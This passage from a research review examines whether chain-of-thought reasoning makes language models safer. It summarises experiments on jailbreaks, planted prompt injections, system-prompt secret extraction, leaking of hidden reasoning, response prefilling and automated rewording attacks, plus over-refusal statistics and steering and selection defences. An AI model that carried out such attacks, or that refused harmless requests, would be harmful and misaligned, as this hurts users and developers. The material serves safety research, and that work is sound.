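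Honesty about actions depends on all of a model's training, so the failure does not count against deliberative alignment in particular. It does show that greater capability was not enough to achieve these alignment goals. External testing, rather than the model's own reasoning, exposed the regression.

A month later OpenAI revised the rules themselves. The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal, public framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. This requires a model to do more than match a request to the rule for its category. An academic variant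 of deliberative alignment, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), addresses a similar difficulty by adding example cases to the rules, because cases convey context-dependent decisions better than a list of rules does.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, doubts that the change goes very deep. He thinks the five values are still rules of action, unlike Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character, and that the gap between the two companies has widened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the values and will publish the results later.

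## Safety experiments: what happens when a model reasons for longer, shorter or not at all

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, but the models differ in both training and reasoning, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A cleaner experiment keeps the weights fixed and varies only the chain of thought. If the reasoning itself aligns the model, a longer chain should make the model safer, and switching it off should make the model less safe.

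### More reasoning against an attacker

In *Trading inference time compute for adversarial robustness*, OpenAI ran this experiment on o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers varied the reasoning effort they asked for, but did not train the models against the attacks. Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In the simplest, the model had to do arithmetic while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker's goal was, for example, to make the model answer 42 or give the right answer plus one.

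The researchers also varied the attacker's strength, such as the number of misleading examples or the number of attempts by an attacking model that could learn from its failures. At any fixed strength, the attack success rate on arithmetic tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. It also fell to zero in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model was reading. In a few cases the success rate rose before it fell, because with very little reasoning the model could not carry out the attacker's instruction.

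The results were less clear for real safety policies. On a set of 60 harmful requests combined with 35 known jailbreaks, more reasoning made the models safer, even when only the worst tenth of the responses counted. But when another model could reword the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. OpenAI attributes this to ambiguity in the task, because once a rewording removes the harmful intent, a general answer may comply with the policy even though the automated grader marks it as a violation. That explanation is plausible for the examples in the paper, but it also means that extra reasoning helps little where the policy does not make clear whether a response is allowed.

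Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, so the chance of success per attempt fell from about 9% to about 4%. The three levels in between took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts and did not differ clearly, since each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once at the highest level, compared with 99% at the lowest.

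OpenAI found two other exceptions. First, some attacks make the model reason less, and these worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Second, at all but the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. OpenAI describes models caught in unproductive loops, though a confusing attack might cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

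The paper lists four conditions for a safe response: the model must distinguish instructions from data, a rule must exist, the model must know it, and the model must apply it to an unfamiliar case. OpenAI argues that more reasoning helps only with applying the rule. The other three conditions depend on the people who write the rules and on training or the prompt.

### When the attacker can read the chain

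In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a budget of between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. If the reasoning reached the budget, the software ended it and prompted the model for its final answer. If the model stopped early, the software added "Wait" to keep it going.

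With the larger budget, QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%. It also protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. In both tests, the prompt specified what the model should ignore or protect. Extra reasoning made little difference when models had to rely on their training to recognise harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget.

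These figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the chain of thought instead, more reasoning made every result worse. For a 14B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of being unsafe, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens contains an unsafe one is

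$$P \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Extending a chain keeps everything already in it, so it can never improve the chain's score on this measure.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A planted instruction that appears in the chain usually does no harm if the final answer ignores it, but a password that appears there is no longer secret. Developers can hide the chain, but participants in a public contest got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times. Hiding the chain also doesn't prevent harm from some models that call outside tools while they reason, because they can act before they answer. In a simulated test of this, the resistance of Phi-4-Reasoning, an open model from Microsoft, fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000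 tokens.

### Switching the reasoning on and off

Ri and colleagues, whose classifier predicted refusals from the first reasoning token, ran the most detailed tests of whether the rest of the reasoning matters. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, each on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts, many of which looked harmful. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers judged it to be one. They used the harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

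The AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 reported earlier comes from testing the classifier on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so the classifier did more than distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its yes-or-no predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) of 76% to 88%. The identity of the first token predicted very little, so the information was in the model's hidden state. This signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, before the model had written anything.

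Prediction alone does not show that the model has decided. The classifier might recognise types of request that the model usually refuses after thinking about them. Ri and colleagues therefore cut the chains off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each point. If the model refuses with probability $q$ after a given cut, the disagreement among its answers is

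$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when every answer is the same. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the chain, roughly what one gets if 95% of the answers agree, and it fell further after that. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after this point. The measure is slightly less direct than that conclusion, since eight answers that agree after a fifth of the chain might all have changed if the model had reasoned to the end.

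Switching reasoning off gives a better idea of its total effect. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. The outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. It changed on as many as 30% of prompts, but reasoning did not make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With reasoning on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both attack success and over-refusal. Forcing the models to reason past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

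The text of the chains occasionally affected the final answers. In 15% to 34% of chains, the model shifted at least once from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. Between 71% and 92% of these shifts had no statistically significant effect on the final answers. The rest nearly always pushed the outcome in the direction the text suggested. On average there was one effective shift for every five to eleven chains, so real deliberation was uncommon.

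Ri and colleagues also tried to make the model deliberate more without changing its weights. One method starts the chain with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." Another, a form of prompted self-critique, pauses every 32 tokens, prompts the model to judge whether its text is harmful, and discards the last passage if the answer is yes. The table gives attack success and over-refusal as percentages, and lower is better for both.

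| | No intervention | Safety sentence | Repeated self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 86.9 / 6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 38.0 / 43.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 32.7 / 70.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 29.8 / 42.7 |

Neither method improved both figures for any model. Self-critique had almost no effect on Qwen, and it made Phi refuse most of the harmless prompts. Six training methods designed to make reasoning safer also failed to improve both figures for any model.

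### Models that are safer without reasoning

Other experiments found that reasoning makes some models less safe. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All three resisted jailbreaks well with the chain of thought disabled and poorly with it enabled. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found a smaller drop in safety in Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. On questions about deception, its safety score was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

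*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem in the distilled models to the start of the reasoning chain. It tracked a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, which the distilled models share with ordinary chat models from the same families. This activity was similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful request. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the distilled models, which nearly always begin with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright".

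To test whether this drop causes unsafe answers, Yang and colleagues forced the chain to start with the word "Safety". The attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. This is stronger evidence than a classifier's prediction because the researchers changed the start of the chain and fewer attacks succeeded.

Yang and colleagues then trained one artificial token to go at the start of the reasoning, leaving the rest of the model frozen. For the 8B model, this token consists of just 4,096 numbers. It lowered attack success on ordinary harmful requests to 2.2%, but raised over-refusal from 5.2% to 11.6%. In the 7B model, over-refusal rose from 13.2% to 37.2%. The token was less effective against jailbreaks. A similar token trained for the start of the prompt made the models no safer. So a very small inference-time intervention can make a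 weakly aligned reasoning model much safer, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, the same side effect that Ri and colleagues found.

Chen and colleagues dealt with the problem through training. They first trained a small classifier to predict which requests a safe model refuses. The safe model can be the reasoning model itself with its chain of thought disabled. They then trained the reasoning model so that its internal representation of a request predicts the classifier's output, and taught it to refuse harmful requests before starting a chain of thought. They discarded the classifier after training, so the method adds no compute per query.

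The success rate of an automated attack that keeps rewriting its request fell from 44–69% across six models to below 4%. The training data imitated a range of attack styles, so the models might do worse against an unfamiliar one. Still, if these models' safety had come from the chain of thought, making the decision before the chain should have made them less safe.

The pattern may extend beyond refusals. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an outside tool. When they altered the internal signal for that choice, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often gave reasons for the new choice rather than against it.

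### Are the models too small?

The main tests used models with at most 20 billion parameters, a limitation Ri and colleagues acknowledge. Leading commercial models may use their reasoning better. Ri and colleagues also examined Qwen3-32B and again found that, at the first reasoning token, hidden states differed strongly between responses that ended in refusal and those that ended in compliance. They did not repeat the full set of experiments on that model, which is still small by current standards.

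*PowerBench* (2026) tested eight more recent models, some of them commercial, on requests that would shift power from some people to others. Turning reasoning on made them refuse less, as it did for three of Ri and colleagues' four models. The odds of refusal fell to 0.31 times their value without reasoning at the first level of effort and to 0.21 times that value at the second. A model that had refused half of the requests would then refuse about 24% at the first level and 17% at the second. The result suggests that reasoning can have a large effect on newer models, but the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.88 for the first level, and a lower refusal rate is not necessarily a safety failure.

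OpenAI's results for o1-preview remain the best evidence that a commercial model gets safer with more reasoning. But outsiders cannot examine o1-preview's hidden states to see when it decides, and the clearest gains came from tasks with explicit instructions. The objection about size is therefore a good reason not to apply the exact percentages to frontier models, but it is not evidence that those models deliberate more.

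### Who gets the credit for an early decision

A second reply is that an early decision may be what good safety training produces, at least for obvious requests. On this view, the early decisions that Ri and colleagues found are a sign that the training worked.

This is a reasonable defence of the models, but the credit belongs to training, not test-time compute. When a model finishes reading a prompt, it has not yet written any reasoning tokens, so its hidden state depends only on the prompt and the weights. A model that answers immediately does the same computation to read the prompt. If the hidden state already contains the right decision, that decision must come from training-time alignment, which set the weights.

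Reasoning may still have helped during training. Deliberative alignment trains a model on its own chains of thought about safety rules, which could teach it to recognise immediately what it previously had to work out. Extra training computation would then replace computation for each query.

Two further results suggest that training matters more than reasoning at inference time. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. Training on the reasons alone produced far fewer refusals of harmless requests in all four model families. Prompting the models to think step by step, without changing their weights, had only small and inconsistent effects. Prompting is a weak substitute for learned reasoning, so this result does not rule out a larger effect in models trained to reason.

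The other result comes from a large commercial model, Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that the model responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The share of harmful responses fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. The improvement appeared both with and without extended thinking, so longer reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

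### When the harm has to be inferred

A model can decide early only if it recognises the harm as it reads the request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested cases where this is difficult. They split a harmful goal into pieces, none of which stated it in full, and scattered them through a long text. The final question was neutral, so the model had to combine the pieces before it could tell what it was helping with.

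Across 15 models, answers were safe on average at least 95% of the time when the text stated the harmful request outright, but between 40% and 60% of the time when the model had to infer the request. GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed harmless goals from similar pieces almost every time, so the failures were not mainly due to missing information.

More reasoning helped considerably here. The table shows the percentage of safe answers from the larger GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of effort.

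| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pieces and the question | 72 | 91 | 92 |
| Pieces spread through 64,000 tokens of text | 12 | 40 | 63 |

With texts of 16,000 tokens, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's responses that failed because the model did not recognise the harmful goal fell from 72.7% at low reasoning effort to 13.0% at high effort. This resembles o1's handling of the encoded request. A single pass through the prompt may be enough to recognise a request for help with identity theft, but not to assemble a goal from several hints and judge it. Ri and colleagues cite a similar pattern in ordinary reasoning tasks, where researchers could often predict the answer to an easy question before the model began reasoning, but did much worse on harder ones.

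Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, analysed the internal states of three models and found that harmful and harmless prompts differed more at the start of the final answer than at the start of the reasoning. This suggests that some of the ability to tell harmful from harmless requests develops after the reasoning starts. The finding does not contradict Ri and colleagues, because a trained classifier can find a small but reliable difference that an overall comparison misses.

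Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it fully achieved the harmful goal, so partial help counted as safe. Some of the improvement they measured may also come from the model refusing more readily, as GPT-OSS-20B did when it reasoned more in Ri and colleagues' test. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason about its safety policies, and models without that training may gain less. Even at high effort, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe answers in 37% of the longest cases.

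## Add-on experiments: what external selection still gains on models trained to reason

If learned reasoning had fully replaced external selection, a reasoning model's first answer would be about as good as the best of several, and adding a selector would improve results little. A large improvement would mean that reasoning had replaced selection only in part. Neither result is conclusive by itself, because a selector may add nothing if it is bad at recognising good answers, and may add a lot only because it uses several times as much computation or because the model's training was weak.

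### Choosing the answer least like the base model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, added selection to models trained in the style of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The students were six small chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and no reasoning training. The teachers were seven reasoning models, QwQ-32B and six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the teachers' chains of thought and answers, and the students trained on what remained. This produced 42 trained students, 12 of which also went through reinforcement learning with Llama Guard supplying the reward.

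The researchers then sampled eight answers to each request and chose one without using a reward model. They reasoned that unsafe answers come from habits that a student keeps from its base model (here, the same student before safety training). Both versions read the request and the answer, and the software compares their hidden states at the last token, $h_{\mathrm{student}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{base}}$, in the twelfth layer:

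$$s(y) = \frac{h_{\mathrm{student}} \cdot h_{\mathrm{base}}}{\|h_{\mathrm{student}}\|\,\|h_{\mathrm{base}}\|}$$

The user gets the answer with the lowest similarity $s$.

The table shows averages across the students. The three benchmarks are DAN, which is a set of jailbreaks from real use, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT. The last column averages each student's percentage reduction, so it differs from the reduction calculated from the averages in the two columns before it.

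| | Attack success, one answer (%) | Attack success, selected from eight (%) | Average reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning: DAN | 25.8 | 19.6 | 28.2 |
| After fine-tuning: WildJailbreak | 25.4 | 19.1 | 31.3 |
| After fine-tuning: StrongREJECT | 20.7 | 14.7 | 35.4 |
| After reinforcement learning: DAN | 23.9 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| After reinforcement learning: WildJailbreak | 23.2 | 16.2 | 35.3 |
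| After reinforcement learning: StrongREJECT | 15.1 | 8.8 | 48.0 |

For the fine-tuned students, picking one of the eight at random changed attack success by less than 3% on average, so the gain came from the selector. In the best cases, selection removed most of the attack success that remained after training. The 14B Qwen student complied with 40.0% of the DAN requests before safety training, 13.6% after learning from a 14B teacher, and 3.5% when selection was added. Across all seven teachers, selection reduced this student's attack success on DAN by 57% on average, more than for any smaller student.

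Selection also made the students less accurate after fine-tuning, by an average of 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the 14B student with the 14B teacher, MMLU accuracy fell from 59.8% to 43.4%. The selector favors the answer least like the base model's, even when the question is harmless and the base model knows the answer. Using the best layer for each model and benchmark instead of the twelfth removed the average loss, but that choice relies on the test results, so it shows only the most that changing the layer could recover. After reinforcement learning, the reported loss on GSM8K was 5.3%, but this figure is doubtful because nearly all the scores behind it are identical to those from before reinforcement learning. Neither test measures over-refusal.

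Choosing answers by the student's certainty, measured by how concentrated its token probabilities were, made safety much worse. Attack success rose by 46% on DAN, 76% on WildJailbreak and 87% on StrongREJECT after fine-tuning, and by 54%, 94% and 146% after reinforcement learning. The students evidently tended to be more certain of their unsafe answers, so their confidence did not reflect whatever they had learned about evaluating answers.

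### Why one chain leaves the outcome uncertain

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how a mad scientist in a novel might make a virus deadlier. In one chain of thought, a 1.5B student cites the safety rules and declines. In another, it wrongly applies the rules on hate speech and harassment, finds no violation and decides to comply.

Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives an unsafe answer to a harmful request. With one answer per request, the attack success rate is the average of $q$ over all requests. With eight independent answers and a perfect selector, which picks a safe answer whenever there is one, the rate is the average of $q^8$. Suppose the rate with one answer is 20%. If the model always fails on one fifth of the requests and never on the rest, selection cannot help. If it fails half the time on two fifths of them and never on the rest, a perfect selector would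 reduce the rate to $0.4 \times 0.5^8$, or about 0.16%. Pathmanathan and Huang found many requests on which a student model failed at first but gave a safe answer in more than half of the eight samples.

A chain of thought can add to this uncertainty. If $q_c$ is the probability of an unsafe answer after a particular chain $c$, the total variation splits into two parts:

$$q(1-q) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[q_c(1-q_c)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_c(q_c)$$

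The first term is the variation among answers that follow the same chain, and the second is the variation between chains. The resampling experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues shows that the second term matters. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is usually settled early in a chain, so a chain that starts badly will usually end badly, and making it longer may not help. Eight separate chains give a selector alternatives to choose from. The variation between chains is compatible with their finding that refusal is largely predictable at the first token, because those predictions were still often wrong.

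The same randomness helps an attacker who can ask again. Pathmanathan and Huang also tested PAIR, an adaptive attack in which another language model rewrites the request for up to eight rounds. Training on the teachers' reasoning reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to 68% on a 1B Llama model and from 68% to 18% on a 7B Qwen model. Selection then added little protection, lowering the rate to 66% on the Llama model and leaving it at 18% on the Qwen model.

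### Whether better training would remove the gain

Selection still seems to help after reinforcement learning, but the evidence comes from only three teachers and four students, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Across those 12 pairings, reinforcement learning barely changed the safety of a single answer. Average attack success went from 24.2% to 23.9% on DAN, from 21.8% to 23.2% on WildJailbreak and from 16.0% to 15.1% on StrongREJECT. Because reinforcement learning had so little effect here, the results are weak evidence about how much selection would help after reinforcement learning that worked.

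The choice of teacher also mattered. The 1B Llama student complied with 24.9% of StrongREJECT requests before safety training. That figure fell to 8.9% with an 8B teacher but rose to 45.0% with a 70B teacher. Results differ almost as much between other training recipes. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues on a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three published methods reduced attack success on StrongREJECT from 66.0% to 51.8%, 45.2% and 25.6%. Adding a selector to a badly trained model may therefore only make up for the poor training.

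Part of the problem may be that these students were distilled from another model, whereas OpenAI's models learned from their own chains of thought. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusal so that it writes its own safety reasoning, then trains it on the result, which keeps the training text close to what the model would normally write. A 0.6B Qwen model trained this way was safer than one trained with GRPO and reasoned about as well. Repeating the best-of-eight test on models trained with ThinkSafe would show how much of the gain depends on imitating another model.

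Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the leftover uncertainty to reasoning training because their selector changed attack success by less than 3% on ordinary instruction-tuned models. Their data do not establish this, since the eight samples from those models may also have included safe answers that were not the ones least like the base model. Llama Guard also filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the final answers. The selector did not use Llama Guard's scores, so it could not exploit them directly, but all the results are subject to that classifier's errors.

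### Other safety methods from 2026

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid changing answers that would have been safe anyway. They trained a small network to estimate $V$, the probability that the finished answer will be safe, from the generating model's hidden state. At each step, the software draws several candidate tokens from the model and keeps the first one for which $V$ is at least a threshold $c$. If none qualifies, it keeps the one with the highest $V$. Acceptable tokens keep their original relative probabilities, whereas Controlled Decoding adjusts the probability of every token.

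The threshold limits how many safe answers the filter disturbs. When $V$ drops below $c$, less than a share $c$ of the possible continuations end safely. For each safe answer the filter interrupts, it must therefore interrupt more than $(1-c)/c$ unsafe ones. If a share $p$ of the model's answers to a prompt is safe, only $1-p$ is unsafe, which gives

$$\text{share of safe answers disturbed} \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

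For $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, this is at most 2.8%. Since the true $V$ is unknown, Einbinder and colleagues use a separate set of safe answers to set the threshold for a chosen rate of needless intervention.

In one comparison, the method raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails, but the chosen settings allowed it to interfere with up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers respectively. Controlled Decoding reached only 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%, though at the weakest setting tested. The base models were instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The paper does not present any of them as a reasoning model. In principle, the method could also filter a chain of thought, since $V$ concerns only how the response ends.

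*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) starts from reasoning models. Its method, SafeThink, scores the chain of thought with a safety reward model and inserts a short corrective phrase when the score crosses a threshold. Correcting the first few steps is often enough to make the final answer safe, much as forcing the first word was for Yang and colleagues. This is a second case of an outside scorer improving a reasoning model, although SafeThink mainly restores earlier safety training that reasoning training had damaged.

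*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) introduces GGRO, which uses the reward model's gradients to find tokens that would raise the score. GGRO inserts these tokens where the language model is most uncertain, generates several continuations and keeps the best. To test it, Lin and Zhang began each reply to a harmful request with "Sure, I can help with that." Llama 3.1 8B then complied 54.0% of the time without intervention, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. On 100 requests to Qwen3-8B, attack success was 25% without intervention, 14% with best-of-64 and 11% with GGRO. Qwen3-8B can reason before answering, but they do not state whether it did so here. The main safety tests limited responses to 256 tokens, which would leave little room for a chain of thought.

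Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA, which calibrates the balance between a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for harm before a decoding method uses the combined score. On 3B Llama and Qwen models without reasoning training, best-of-N performed best among the methods that leave the weights frozen. But Safe RLHF, which trains the weights with separate helpfulness and harm scores, gave a better balance on the Llama model.

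| Method | Base models | Were they reasoning models? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by difference from the base model | Six students, 0.5B to 14B | Yes, through distillation |
| SafeThink | Models fine-tuned to reason | Yes |
| Value-filtered decoding | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B | Not presented as such |
| GGRO | Llama 3B and 8B, with one test on Qwen3-8B | Llama no, Qwen unclear |
| LARA | Llama 3B and Qwen 3B, with one check on Llama 8B | No |

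Success in the last three rows is therefore evidence that external selection and steering still help ordinary models, which can be explained without reference to reasoning models.

### The missing test at equal tokens

None of these experiments gives a reasoning model the selector's extra tokens to use on a longer chain. Suppose an ordinary response takes 500 tokens. Eight of them take 4,000, and the selector adds some computation of its own. A fair test would fix that total and compare three ways of using it:

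1. The model writes one chain of about 4,000 tokens, either at a higher effort setting or with the software prompting it to continue.
2. The model writes eight ordinary responses, and a selector returns one.
3. The model writes eight ordinary responses, and the system refuses if at least $k$ of them are refusals.

The baseline would be one ordinary response. The selector in the second arm could be a reward model or another reasoning model. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains small reasoning models to compare candidates, and notes that a poor selector often limits the gain from parallel sampling. If a test used only one selector, a small gain could therefore be due to a weak selector rather than absorption.

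Voting is worth including because a classifier can label each response as a refusal or a compliant answer, and these labels can replace the common final answer that CRISP relies on. Suppose the model independently refuses each harmful request 80% of the time and each harmless one 10% of the time. With $k = 1$, almost no attack succeeds, but over-refusal rises to 57%. With $k = 4$, attack success falls from 20% to about 1% and over-refusal from 10% to about 0.5%. Real models would gain less because they fail consistently on some requests, but this simple rule could still beat a sophisticated selector.

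The models should have been trained directly with reinforcement learning, not by imitating a teacher model. GPT-OSS-120B, with its adjustable reasoning effort, would be a practical start, but only a developer could run the full test on a frontier model. The requests should include plain harmful ones, jailbreaks, harmful goals that the model has to infer from scattered hints, harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary questions. An adaptive attacker should target each complete system, including its selector.

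The experiments should also vary the number of samples, because *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as best-of-N draws more samples. Detecting a difference between 15% and 12% attack success with 80% probability takes about 2,000 separate requests per arm, so StrongREJECT, with 313, is too small. Researchers could measure the uncertainty for each request by repeating it, as *The Instability of Safety* (2025) does with 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds each.

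Separate judges should score safety and helpfulness, and neither judge should have been used in training or selection. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate both, its ratings for the two correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for dedicated reward and cost models. A general-purpose judge could therefore miss a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

Existing results suggest that whether selecting among several short chains beats one long chain will depend on the request. Several chains look more promising for ordinary jailbreaks, where Ri and colleagues gained little from longer reasoning, but eight short chains might all miss a harm that the model has to infer. If selecting among short chains did better at equal tokens and equal over-refusal, the next step would be to train the model on the selected answers, as BOND does, and repeat the comparison. If the gain then disappeared,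 that would show that the weights could absorb it.

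## Serving measurements: why reasoning tokens fitted production systems and reward-model loops did not

A company that adopts any of these methods has to run it for many people at once on shared hardware, so besides token count it has to consider memory, waiting time and the software that schedules requests. Reasoning tokens and reward-guided decoding place very different demands on all three.

### How a server generates text

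A server handles each request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decoding, it produces one token per pass, and each pass has to wait for the one before. The attention layers use intermediate results, called keys and values, from every earlier token. The server keeps these in a key-value cache in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 16-bit precision, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, or 66 megabytes for a 500-token answer and about a gigabyte for 8,000 tokens. The weights take another 16 gigabytes.

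Every decoding pass reads all of those weights from memory, whether it serves one request or a hundred. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, point out that small batches therefore leave part of the GPU's computing capacity unused. Servers use that capacity by decoding many requests together. Because answers finish at different times, servers rely on continuous batching, which gives a free place in the batch to a waiting request at the next step. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, tracks the requests that join, leave or move within the running batch, as the code in its *logits processors* guide shows.

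Most chat products also stream their answers. The server sends each token as soon as the model produces it, so the user can start reading long before the answer is complete.

### Reasoning tokens are ordinary output

A server handles a chain of thought as a longer output. The same model generates it, with the same cache and in the same batch as everything else, so it needs no second model or new scheduler. The main addition is a parser, which vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* guide describes: it finds the markers around the chain and puts the text between them in a separate field. Streaming works as before, with the reasoning in one field and the answer in another.

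The server can also cap the length of the reasoning chain for each request, much as Wu and colleagues did in their safety experiments. At the limit, it forces the model to write the closing marker, and the operator can add a short transition sentence so that the reasoning doesn't end abruptly. For models that can work with or without reasoning, a request can switch reasoning off by setting the effort to "none", or on by setting it to "low", "medium" or "high".

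The cap on reasoning tokens is useful because some models don't stop reasoning by themselves. In a forum post, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, a user describes extracting data from document images with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. On dense pages, the model went into long reasoning loops and used up all its output tokens before producing any data. The cap was not yet a regular sampling setting in that version's Python interface, so even serving reasoning tokens required some new engineering.

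### What a reward model adds at every token

If a server generates a 500-token answer with ARGS, the token-by-token method of Khanov and colleagues, and considers 10 candidates for each token, it needs 5,000 reward evaluations. If the reward model reads the whole answer so far each time, it processes about 1.25 million tokens, not counting the prompt. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) avoids most of this processing with a reward model that reads only from left to right. Such a model can cache its earlier computations, so each evaluation processes one new token and the total falls to 5,000 tokens.

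Published measurements of the slowdown differ widely. Khanov and colleagues reported a slowdown of only 1.9 times and suggested reducing it further by scoring the candidates in parallel. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* tested the same method with a generator and a reward model of 1 billion parameters each. The method made about 597 reward calls per summary and took 32 minutes to write 100 summaries, compared with 2 minutes without guidance. The reward model was larger relative to the generator in this test, but much of the difference probably comes from how well each implementation batches the candidates and reuses the cache. The 5,000 evaluations are therefore a poor guide to how long a well-engineered system would take.

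The reward model also takes up memory. At 16-bit precision, 7 billion parameters occupy 14 gigabytes, enough to hold the Llama cache for about 107,000 tokens, or thirteen chains of 8,000 tokens. Researchers often give the reward model its own hardware. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026), which presents a search method that can return to earlier reasoning steps, ran the generator and the process reward model on separate A100 GPUs. The extra memory would matter less in a large service, because all requests can share one reward model, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model is only a tenth the size of a 70-billion-parameter generator.

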